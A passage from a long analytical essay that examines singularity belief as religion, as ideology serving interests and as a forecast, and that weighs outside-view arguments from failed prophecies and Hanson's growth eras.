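In his 2010 book, Geraci wrote that the AI faith "directly borrows" its view of the world from apocalyptic Judaism and Christianity, a stronger claim than that it resembles them. He makes the claim more broadly in a later book about AI in India and the United States. In an extract that ThePrint published as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he writes that the salvation promised by science and technology has its roots in Christian theology.

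The descent from religion is easy to document for one author, the physicist Frank Tipler. He expects life to spread through the universe and finally reach an "Omega Point", which he identifies with God. He acknowledges taking the term from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought evolution was leading all life towards union with God.

It is less clear whether Kurzweil borrowed from Teilhard. Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion, notes that Kurzweil's first three epochs (matter, life and mind) and his last (a universe that wakes up) correspond to Teilhard's stages, although Kurzweil names no source for them. The first three are weak evidence of borrowing, because matter, life and minds appeared in that order and anyone dividing up the history of the universe would probably list them that way. The last is better evidence, because nothing in the history of computing suggests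 that the universe should end as a single mind. Even so, Kurzweil could have got that idea from Tipler or science fiction rather than directly from Teilhard.

Religion isn't needed to explain where Good's argument for an intelligence explosion came from. He started from the observation that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and a reader can follow every step without holding any view about where history is heading. Vinge started from trends in hardware and his difficulties as a novelist. It is therefore more plausible that Kurzweil's and Tipler's accounts of how history ends came from religion than that the idea of an intelligence explosion did.

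Historians also disagree about a broader version of the claim, that the whole modern idea of progress is Christian salvation in secular form. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued that it is. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg objected that the idea of progress developed independently, and that calling everything modern "secularized" brings theology into it unacknowledged. The evidence varies by country. The French writers on progress were mostly hostile to the Church, but in Britain Joseph Priestley and many others considered scientific progress part of God's plan. Krüger thinks the belief in a singularity continues this British tradition, and that transhumanists and theologians today both have reasons to deny it, because many transhumanists want to be purely scientific and many theologians want to keep transhumanists at a distance.

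Geraci's comparison of countries suggests a better test. If the belief depends on a Christian inheritance, engineers in India should be less likely to expect a singularity than American engineers with the same training and exposure to Kurzweil's books. If the two groups are equally likely to expect it, the inheritance probably matters little, at least once the idea exists. A researcher would have to match the groups carefully, because Indian engineers also read American books and work for American companies.

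The idea of the Singularity has also influenced religion. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association published a document that matches the Singularity with the Millennium of Mormon prophecy, and matches uploading and life extension with resurrection in changed bodies. Its members found the Singularity compatible with a faith they already had. Their example shows how easily the two sets of ideas fit together, but it isn't evidence that the idea of the Singularity came from religion.

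### What the belief does for believers

A belief can work like a religion in someone's life whatever its content or history. To find out whether belief in the Singularity does, a researcher has to study believers as well as books. The anthropologist Beth Singler spent time with transhumanists and groups interested in the Singularity, online and in person. She found hope at their events but also despair, including among people frightened by Roko's basilisk. She compares the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain or lose. Her fieldwork shows that the belief can affect people's emotional lives deeply, but it cannot show how many believers are affected in this way.

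A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 is a more extreme example. Members were to send messages about the Singularity to friends or strangers by 20:45 on the first day of every month. One sample message read, "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia: Singularity2045." The group treated 2045 as a deadline and said that raising awareness would make the event come sooner. Its administrators included Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, and Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing.

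A cut-off time of 20:45, which echoes the year 2045, looks more like ritual than a practical choice, and writing to strangers is ordinary evangelism. The claim that awareness brings the event closer could be sensible, because publicity could attract money and researchers to AI. But the sample message would have given a stranger little idea of what to fund. The instructions to send messages also don't prove that anyone sent them. In a LessWrong discussion of the group, one participant was disturbed by it and hoped that Anissimov and de Grey had merely joined for publicity and received their administrative rights from someone else. Another was more bothered by people who said things like "The Singularity is my retirement plan" and used the Singularity as an excuse for underachieving.

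A third participant in that discussion objected that a religion involves practices as well as hypotheses, including worship, fellowship, the study of texts, the instruction of children, weddings, funerals and gifts to institutions. By this standard, belief in the Singularity is a partial match at most. Believers have had meetings, admired leaders, long texts that newcomers are told to read, and organizations funded by donations. Few have had any form of worship, and hardly any hold weddings or funerals based on the belief. Political parties and football clubs also have meetings, leaders and donors, so the practices that believers lack matter more to the comparison than the ones they have.

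Surveys of believers are scarce. Hughes reports a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members. About two-thirds of those who answered called themselves atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort and not from God. Eight per cent were Christian and four per cent Buddhist. This fits the theory that people without a religion find a substitute in technology, but it would also fit if non-religious people are just more likely to join clubs about science. The survey covered transhumanists in general, and Hughes says only a minority of them expected a singularity by 2050.

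Researchers could test whether belief in a singularity substitutes for religion by following people who leave a church and seeing whether they become more likely to hold the belief than similar people who stay. They could also check whether believers fear death less after they adopt the belief. Yudkowsky's relief from guilt and Brin's refusal to accept the alternative suggest that the belief gives some people what a religion might, but these are the recollections of two unusually articulate writers.

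### When the date passes

Critics often assume that believers in a singularity will react to a failed date as members of a doomsday cult would. This assumption goes back to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who predicted a great flood for December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the group believed more firmly and began looking for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have given up jobs or possessions for a prophecy find it painful to admit a mistake, and new converts make the prophecy seem more credible.

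The book's account now appears to be wrong. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to show that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. The researchers also interfered with the group. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that observers made up about a third of its members, and *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* reports that the researchers fabricated psychic messages and meddled in a child welfare investigation.

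Later studies had already cast doubt on the theory. Kelly, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, writes that researchers who observed other groups generally failed to replicate the result. In 1962, for example, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a Pentecostal group whose members had waited in underground shelters for a nuclear attack. When the attack did not come, the members kept their faith but made no new effort to convert outsiders. A 1985 article, as summarized by The Journalist's Resource, found that groups may not regard a failed prediction about the physical world as a spiritual failure. Members may decide that the event took place in an invisible world, or that God was testing them.

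Yudkowsky had relied on Festinger's book in an essay about how groups become more extreme when their moderate members leave, so believers in the Singularity had accepted the story too. One LessWrong reader noted the irony that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues made a prediction, saw it fail, and then persuaded a great many people that it was true.

Few believers in a singularity have faced the kind of test Festinger described. He expected stronger belief only among people who were deeply convinced, had acted on the belief in ways that were hard to undo, and then met a refutation they could not deny. Kurzweil's date of 2045 and the end of Vinge's range, 2030, are both still in the future. Yudkowsky's T-shirts in 1998 read "Singularity 2005", but he called this a target and not a prediction, so he had no failed prediction to retract in 2005.

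The cases on record are mixed. Yudkowsky stopped giving target dates and changed his mind about whether a singularity would be good, but neither change was because of a missed date. In 2025 Altman reinterpreted the event as something gradual that had already begun. On Krüger's reading, Kurzweil brought his schedule forward. In 1999 he expected humans and machines to have merged by 2099, and in 2005 he put the Singularity in 2045. These may be different events, but he did not push his schedule back.

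Alexander Chislenko, another commentator in Hanson's debate, gave up the idea of a single decisive event before any predicted date had passed, and his reasoning was not what one would usually expect from a committed cult member. Over 25 years he had watched people extrapolate population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computing power. They always picked the quantity that was growing fastest, and in every case before computing, the growth had slowed or people's enthusiasm had moved on. He came to expect periods of rapid change in many areas instead of one point at which everything changes.

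Krüger suggests another kind of reinterpretation. He writes that transhumanists were confident around 2000 that technology would soon solve every human problem, but were disappointed by the end of the decade. In his account, belief in the Singularity then relieved them of having to find solutions, because they expected a superintelligence to do it for them. This may describe some people, but the Singularity was already at the centre of the Extropians' debate in 1998, and Yudkowsky founded an institute to pursue it in 2000, well before the disappointment set in.

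### "The Rapture of the Nerds"

Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, and critics use the phrase to dismiss the belief without further argument. Hughes makes a more specific criticism. He thinks most people who expect a singularity also expect to be among the lucky few who merge with superintelligence while others stay behind. He finds this most clearly in Moravec, who warned that beings who cannot keep up may become raw material for those who can. But Hughes doesn't say how many believers think this way. He also had a stake in the matter, since he belonged to the left wing of the transhumanist movement and blamed libertarians and believers in the Singularity for pushing that wing off the World Transhumanist Association's board in 2009.

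Some believers have invited the comparison with religion. In 1998, Yudkowsky gave "Techno-Rapture" as another name for the moment when machine intelligence takes off. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a joke photograph of himself as a street prophet announcing the end. Other believers angrily reject the comparison. Hughes quotes a defence that someone, presumably a believer, added to Wikipedia. Its writer argues that people would cause the Singularity, that its outcome is uncertain, that it involves no revenge on unbelievers, and that the belief rests on evidence.

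The best of these points is that the belief involves no supernatural agent. A LessWrong commenter joked that if the Singularity is a religion, it is the only one "with a plausible mechanism of action". Good's mechanism may not work, but Thorstad and Walsh could criticize it with evidence about chips and algorithms, which is not possible with Lindsey's claim about atoms. This refutes the claim that the belief is simply Christianity with computers. It is a weaker objection to Hughes, whose category includes socialists and fascists who relied on no supernatural agent either.

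Believers also say that their claims, unlike those held on faith, can be tested, but religious predictions can be testable too. Lindsey reasoned in 1970 that the prophecies could come true within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948, and 1988 passed without the Rapture. The Singularity is different because people can check some of the steps before the date arrives, such as whether AI systems improve AI research and whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Someone waiting for the Rapture has no comparable steps to check. Lindsey thought he saw some in the politics of the Middle East, but he treated any crisis there as confirmation. A believer in the Singularity who treats every new chatbot as confirmation loses most of this advantage.

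The last reply is that many believers now fear the event more than they hope for it. Yudkowsky, who once awaited a Techno-Rapture, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Religious prophecies also contain plenty of terror, and Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends Geraci's reading to people who expect AI to destroy humanity. But this extension leaves out an important part of Geraci's pattern, in which alienated people look forward to a heavenly world and better bodies. People who expect extinction look forward to neither, and they don't think that believing will save them. If the label "apocalyptic" covers both universal paradise and human extinction, it does little to explain why a person expects either one.

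The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, gives a different answer. He argues that people who predict destruction serve the same interests as people who predict salvation. He may be right about who benefits, but that doesn't make the fearful believers religious.

### What this implies about truth

Anthropologists of religion usually avoid judging whether the beliefs they study are true. When an audience member at Greenbelt, a Christian festival in Britain, asked in 2024 whether AI would lead to fake religions, Singler questioned the word "fake". This restraint is sensible in fieldwork, but it means that readers who cite such research as a refutation are drawing that conclusion themselves.

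A belief's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. The Book of Revelation describes a great star that falls from heaven and poisons the waters, and an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact on a particular day resembles its author in several ways, but people should still judge the prediction by checking the asteroid's orbit. Religious origins don't show that a belief is false either. Priestley was convinced that God had planned the progress of science, and this casts no doubt on his discovery of oxygen. When a belief consoles the person who holds it, as with Brin, there is reason to discount his confidence, because he might have felt just as sure if the evidence had been poor, but no reason to discount an argument that other people can check. None of these comparisons shows how often millenarian beliefs have come true, which is a separate question that requires a count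 of cases.

Hughes's *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* proposes a more modest use. He argues that people in a millenarian frame of mind tend to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic, and that knowing this can help them assess the risks more soberly. But because the bias can run in either direction, knowing about it doesn't show a reader which way to correct. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster from AI may be exaggerating out of dread or playing it down out of hope, and we can tell which only from evidence about AI.

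The comparison with religion has been most useful when believers applied it to one part of their own belief. Anders Sandberg complained in the 1990s that talk of an unknowable future ended discussion just as "It is the Will of God" does, and Hanson quoted him when asking Vinge to give up the word "singularity". Damien Sullivan told Yudkowsky that he had seen nothing to suggest that belief in minds forever beyond human understanding was more than religious faith. Yudkowsky was then arguing that if superintelligent minds exterminated someone, their reasons would be so good that the victim would agree with them if he were equally intelligent. This is much like the traditional answer to why God permits suffering. Yudkowsky dropped the argument when he turned to Friendly AI, though he still expected an intelligence explosion.

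## The fourth account: an ideology that serves interests and shapes events

Adam Becker charges that people who predict destruction serve the same interests as people who predict salvation. This charge is political and doesn't depend on whether the belief resembles a religion. Critics who make this charge treat belief in a singularity as an ideology, meaning a set of ideas that helps some people gain money or power and makes their position look natural. Some add that the belief changes the future it describes, because people who expect superintelligence pay to build it. Either claim could be true without the other.

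### Lanier's complaint from inside the industry

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, made an early version of the charge in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The first five are that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, and that Moore's law will make information systems better as well as faster. The sixth is that computers will soon master matter and life, perhaps in about 2020. In *A harrumph at the Singularity*, Fehlinger (2000) told the Extropians list that its members knew this as "Singularitarian thinking".

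Lanier feared that cybernetic totalism could change human life more than any earlier ideology, because its believers build the technology that everyone else has to use. He drew his evidence from ordinary software. For example, Americans borrowed money they didn't need because crude programs rated their credit and rewarded borrowing. In his view, people who adapt like this make themselves stupid so that the software seems smart. He concluded that AI is better understood as a belief system than as a technology, and that people who believe in it tolerate bad programs now for the sake of an imagined future. He also worried that a fast electronic economy lets people make fortunes in months instead of decades, which leaves them time to get far richer.

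The credit example shows that people adapt to bad software, but a lender can use a crude formula because it is cheap, without believing anything about AI. Lanier's technical argument was stronger. His laptop in 2000 was much faster than the one he had ten years earlier, yet it took all night to index his files, while the old one had taken an hour. He saw no evidence that faster hardware would overcome such problems. This argument is weaker now that computers can write working programs.

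In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge, Kurzweil agreed with at least one of Lanier's objections, the one about subjective experience. A person can therefore expect a singularity without holding all six beliefs. Lanier also asked readers to judge his case against the sixth belief separately.

### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a broader label, TESCREAL, in 2023 and defended it in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe), rationalism (here the community around LessWrong), effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time) and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority). Gebru and Torres regard these as one overlapping bundle with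 shared origins.

Gebru and Torres begin with an engineering argument, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints from their abstract. Engineers can test a system with a specific application against that application's requirements, but AGI has no defined application, so they cannot properly test it for safety. Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. They answer that the values behind the goal come from Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also argues that the pursuit of AGI harms marginalized groups and centralizes power, while talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies evade accountability.

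As evidence about money, they name wealthy backers and cite tens of billions of dollars, according to the summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025). For the link with eugenics, they point to the importance that people in these movements attach to IQ, and to the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957. According to the article on TESCREAL at Kris Yotam's wiki, they also say that the threat of human extinction lets people in the movement justify expensive or harmful projects.

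The funding shows that rich people support AGI research, but they might invest simply because they expect a profit. Transhumanism does have the ancestry the paper describes, but the link is much less clear for the intelligence explosion, since Good's argument doesn't involve breeding better people. The argument about testing is the most useful part of the paper because it would hold even if the history were wrong. Some people inside the bundle accept much the same conclusion. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and wants everyone to stop trying to build it.

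### AGI as a conspiracy theory

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an essay for MIT Technology Review, lists three ingredients of a conspiracy theory: a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering a hidden truth, and a hope of salvation. Will Douglas Heaven, who has reported on AI for more than a decade, finds nearly all of this in talk about AGI. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect and that researchers who believe in AGI have produced remarkable results.

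One of his examples is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. It disappointed many enthusiasts, who then pushed back their predicted dates for AGI instead of doubting that it was attainable. But a reasonable forecaster would also move a forecast from, say, 2027 to 2029 after a disappointing result. The comparison with conspiracy theories fits only people who would keep postponing the date after any number of failures.

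On money, Heaven cites OpenAI's partnership with the chip company Nvidia, worth up to $100 billion, and a second deal with Nvidia's competitor AMD. He quotes the AI scientist Christopher Symons, who thinks companies with so much money don't need to choose practical, solvable problems. On power, the policy researcher Milton Mueller told him that companies and governments gain from claiming they will reach AGI first, in a race with no agreed finish line. On attention, another policy researcher, Tina Law, worried that warnings about extinction distract legislators from inequality and other present harms.

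Heaven's most striking evidence is a remark by a senior executive at an AI company, who said that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. The executive explained that with a later date the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and with an earlier one there would be no point. If companies choose their dates this way, the dates are almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive, because the companies would announce them whether or not it was near. But this is a single anonymous remark, and it may have been a joke.

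Critics also cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the definition's logic straightforwardly commercial. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *The Myth of AGI*, in Tech Policy Press, uses the definition to argue that AGI is a vague term that attracts capital and public money. The definition shows that AGI can mean whatever suits the people using the word. But the companies could still believe in AGI and have chosen a profit threshold because a contract needs something that lawyers can measure.

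Heaven suggests that the hidden elite of this conspiracy theory may be the people who promote it. But they announce their plans and investments publicly, which conspirators don't usually do. The AI researcher David Krueger, who expects AGI in perhaps five years and wants development to stop, told Heaven that the real article of faith is the sceptics' belief that AGI won't arrive, since there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't. That is a fair answer to someone who calls AGI impossible, but it doesn't support his five-year estimate.

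### Where believers and sceptics part

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains the dispute more by people's assumptions about history than by their interests. It calls those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge, Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, think the transformation is inevitable. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

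Sceptics differ in a similar way. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect growth to level off. The main example is Theodore Modis. Kurzweil used Modis's data but rejected his conclusions. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can make meaningful forecasts so far ahead, or that nearer questions should come first.

According to Fisher and Severini, three assumptions divide the camps. The first is that intelligence need not be biological, and that people could recognize it in a machine. The second is that the distant past, sometimes as far back as the Big Bang, is a good guide to the coming decades. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. The third is that innovations will multiply faster than the bottlenecks that slow them. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates, and if the two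 keep pace, it advances steadily. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, which favours the pessimists.

Neither camp can prove its assumptions. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population, but use in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied instead on surveys of experts, but about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these experts had already absorbed the Singularitarian ideas that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

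Fisher and Severini think a believer in AGI has to defend all three assumptions, including continued exponential progress. This is too demanding, since Walsh expected superhuman machines without runaway growth, and Chalmers's argument needs only intelligent behaviour. Only someone who claims that a singularity is certain has to defend all three.

Fisher and Severini's most important point is about competition. Chalmers had described an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, and they add a "competition explosion", which they trace to Vinge's 1993 essay. People who think AGI is coming want to get it before their rivals do. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

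An invented example shows how little belief a company needs to join the race. Suppose that being first is worth $1,000 billion if AGI transforms the economy and nothing if it doesn't, and that joining costs $20 billion and gives a company an even chance of being first. If the company puts the chance of a transformation at 1 per cent, its expected gain is 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000 billion, or $5 billion. That is less than the cost of joining, so it stays out. At 10 per cent, the expected gain is $50 billion and it joins. Joining is worthwhile at anything above 4 per cent, so even executives who doubt that AGI will transform the economy may feel pressure to join.

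Governments can reason in the same way about security. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a popular essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, promises that AGI will bring a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". An official who finds this even slightly plausible has a reason to fund the research, and a rival government's spending then adds another.

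### How a forecast can help to fulfil itself

The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. He defined it as a belief that is false at first but becomes true through the behaviour it causes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls Merton's best-known example, in which customers come to believe that a sound bank is about to fail. They all withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

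Sociologists of expectations apply a similar idea to technology. Harro van Lente described in the 1990s how a promise turns into a requirement once enough people accept it. Moore's law is the usual example, because chip companies came to treat the trend as a schedule. Each company expected its competitors to meet the schedule, so it spent what it had to in order to keep up.

With AI, the process starts with a forecast that machines will soon match people. Investors who find it credible pay for chips, electricity and researchers. Talented people also move into the field to do important or lucrative work. If the extra resources produce more capable machines, observers take this as a sign that the forecast was right and make a bolder one, which attracts more money.

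How far this goes depends on how strongly each step affects the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 10 per cent rise in expectations brings in 20 per cent more investment. This buys 6 per cent more capability than there would otherwise have been, and people raise their expectations by another 6 per cent. The following rounds add 3.6 per cent, 2.16 per cent and so on, until expectations have risen by 25 per cent in total. If the same investment bought 12 per cent more capability, each round would be larger than the last, and growth would continue until money, electricity or good ideas ran short.

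The bank fails purely because of what its customers do, but investment produces more capable machines only if the designs work. Alchemists had patrons for centuries and never made gold. Belief can therefore speed up AGI only if AGI is possible by the methods that people pay for. Progress that follows heavy spending is good evidence that the methods work, but it is weaker evidence for Kurzweil's idea that technology accelerates by a law of its own, because people might have spent the money on something else.

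Warnings can have the same effect as promises, because an ambitious reader who is warned that AGI would be immensely powerful can infer that it would be equally valuable. In his 2023 post about Yudkowsky, which Heaven quotes, Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

### The social singularity

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If engineers warn that a bridge will collapse and the owners repair it, the warning was useful even though the bridge still stands. Jedlička argues that expectations of a technological singularity could work this way, because people who fear it may organize to prevent it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which these expectations become powerful enough to change how AI is developed or governed. This could happen before machines reach any technical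 threshold, and even if they never reach it.

He starts from the idea that people respond to their interpretation of a situation, whether or not it is correct. Workers who blame AI for redundancies that bad management caused will still direct their anger at AI. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and fortunes depend on the technology, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to poison the data companies use to train AI, and the Hollywood writers' demands for rules on AI in 2023.

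Such a movement could draw on public concern about AI. Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. But people can be concerned about a technology and keep using it. Jedlička's historical cases are also discouraging for resisters. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect on its spread. He admits that today's protests are too small to stop AI, that nobody can predict when a larger revolt might happen, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

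The idea of a social singularity fills a gap in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to superintelligence was a decision not to go ahead, but he said little about what would lead people to decide this. Jedlička suggests that belief in the singularity would itself be the cause. But he doesn't say how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so it would be hard to show that his prediction had failed.

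### How much the interests explain

Gebru and Torres group together people who want opposite things. Thiel helped finance Yudkowsky's institute, but according to Perry World House, he now names Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist because he thinks fear of AGI is preparing the way for global tyranny. Globaia, which has put the paper's definitions into a data set, notes that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The label can still describe a premise these people share, that AI will be immensely powerful. It is much less useful for predicting what they will do, since that premise leads some to build faster and others to demand a ban.

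Sceptics have interests too. A company that sells AI may save money if legislators dismiss the risk of extinction as fantasy. Researchers who study present harms compete for grants and attention with those who study extinction risk, and critics also sell books. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI and expects it to be very good for the world, accuses some of those who warn about it of wanting regulations that would protect their companies from competitors. Gebru and Torres make the same kind of accusation from the opposite side. Such accusations are a reason to check someone's claims more carefully, but they can't show which side is right, because both sides have something to gain.

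Some believers have acted against their own commercial interests. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's call for an industry-wide slowdown, such as Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), because a leading company might profit from a slowdown.

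Prospect answers that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that people who fear AI and people who promote it both advertise its awesome power. This may explain why journalists listen to Coxon more than to Bender, but not why Coxon gave up his job. His sincerity doesn't make him right, but it counts against the theory that people warn about superintelligence only to sell it.

A forecast that helps to fulfil itself can also be correct. Someone who said in 2000 that investors would come to believe in human-level AI, pay for it and get it might turn out to have understood the situation well. But they could not also say that human-level AI was bound to come whatever anyone did, because their forecast depends on people continuing to believe and to pay. Fisher and Severini's weak transformationalists can accept this, since they claim only that a transformation is likely, but the strong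 ones have to explain why nobody could have stopped it.

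## Whether the failure of similar beliefs counts against this one

People have predicted the end of the present world many times, and so far they have always been wrong. Many critics take an outside view and think this record is reason enough to dismiss belief in a singularity. But their argument depends on which earlier beliefs are similar enough to count, and believers and sceptics have argued about that for more than twenty years.

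In October 2005, on the successor to the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson proposed collecting every case in which someone predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it, then counting how often such events happened and how soon. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) objected that people who make up a class after hearing the question will choose one that gives the answer they already expect. He asked why the class shouldn't be predictions by people whose names, like Hanson's, end in "N". He thought an outside view required something like a dozen earlier attempts at much the same thing, and that no such record existed for the arrival of AI.

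### taw's count of zero

The LessWrong member taw made the bluntest version of the argument in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (taw, 2010). Taw argued that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, form a huge class with a "consistent 0% success rate", that beliefs in almost omnipotent beings had done no better, and that predictions based on technology that was nowhere near existing had done only slightly better. Taw was puzzled that people who recommended the outside view for everything else thought a singularity likely or nearly certain. In taw's view, they could accept a very low probability, as taw did, find a convincing class in which a singularity was probable, or explain why the outside view fails in this kind of case.

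The post lists no cases, and it is hard to judge whether some beliefs failed. A commenter called Cyan pointed out that the Industrial Revolution produced a new world and that some people saw it coming. In reply, taw said that this change was gradual, whereas believers in a singularity expect a sudden one. Carl Shulman answered that the singularity would be sudden only by the standards of earlier changes. Political beliefs are just as hard to judge. Hughes's definition of millenarian belief includes revolutionary socialists, who succeeded in starting a revolution in Russia but did not create the society they had promised.

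Memory is also a poor source for such a count. When taw said that nobody had predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, a commenter called MatthewB answered that everyone he knew in the intelligence community in the late 1980s had given it ten years at most. Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this track record, and MatthewB replied, "Probably not".

Forecasts of human extinction should be judged separately. All of them have failed, but any record people could read would show only failures, because nobody would be alive to read it if one had come true. This doesn't apply to forecasts of paradise, or of disasters that some people would survive.

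Another commenter asked for a proper data set of big, long-range technological forecasts. He gave cryonics a chance of 5 per cent or more, and said that taw would have to show that similar forecasts succeed much less often before calling this a violation of the outside view. The same standard applies to belief in a singularity. If 5 per cent of similar forecasts succeed, twenty in a row would still fail about 36 per cent of the time, so a record of twenty failures is compatible with that rate.

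### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson had already found a reference class in which a singularity looks likely. In *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), he complained that most writers imagined in detail how a singularity might happen and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in such reasoning. He looked instead at the history of growth, which he described as long steady periods separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

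He gave the numbers for the last three eras in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 9 | not given |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 so far | about 60 times as fast |

Hanson based the hunting figure on population. He assumed that about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million people over 2 million years, a 400-fold increase. That takes between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. For farming and industry he used estimates of world output, which are better but still rough for periods before modern statistics.

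Hanson wrote that if the next jump resembles the last two, the world economy will soon take only a week to a month to double. His own multipliers give a slower result, since dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. Even doubling every three months would make the economy sixteen times larger each year. If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would take about three years to go from the first unusual growth to doubling annually, and it might grow a millionfold within two more years.

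Hanson estimated the timing by comparing the number of doublings in each era. Hunting lasted nine doublings and farming seven, so after ten the industrial era seems overdue to end. Animal brains doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era also lasts sixteen doublings, he expected the next jump by about 2075. The article opens with Hanson saying that he expects such a jump, but he complained on his blog that this was too bold and that his last draft had said only that one "may" come.

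These estimates depend heavily on the choice of unit. Hanson's table contains two switches between eras in roughly 2 million years. If a switch is equally likely in any year, the chance of one in the next fifteen years is about 1 in 67,000. But the table also contains 26 doublings, and a doubling now takes fifteen years. If a switch is equally likely in any doubling, the chance over the same fifteen years is 1 in 13, about 5,000 times higher. Hanson has a reason to prefer doublings, because a larger economy tries out more innovations, but this is a claim about causes that he couldn't have got by counting past cases.

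Hanson and taw reached nearly opposite results partly because Hanson counted events and taw counted predictions. Both could be right, since the jumps that Hanson lists came with little warning. No hunter is known to have forecast farming, for example. Perhaps the world does occasionally change suddenly, but people who predict the change are no better than anyone else at saying when. In that case, the failure of past prophets is a reason to ignore what prophets say, but it doesn't change the probability of a singularity estimated from the history of growth.

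Hanson's class also gives only limited support to belief in Good's intelligence explosion. In each era, growth settles at a new steady exponential rate and never becomes hyperbolic. He also expected the gains to be fairly widely shared, because the first group to adopt a new way of growing has had a smaller advantage each time. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He concluded that nothing like an AI in a basement would take over the world. A commenter on his blog objected that farmers and factory owners couldn't easily hide their methods, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. If so, the gains from the next jump could be shared less equally than the trend suggests.

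### Reference class tennis

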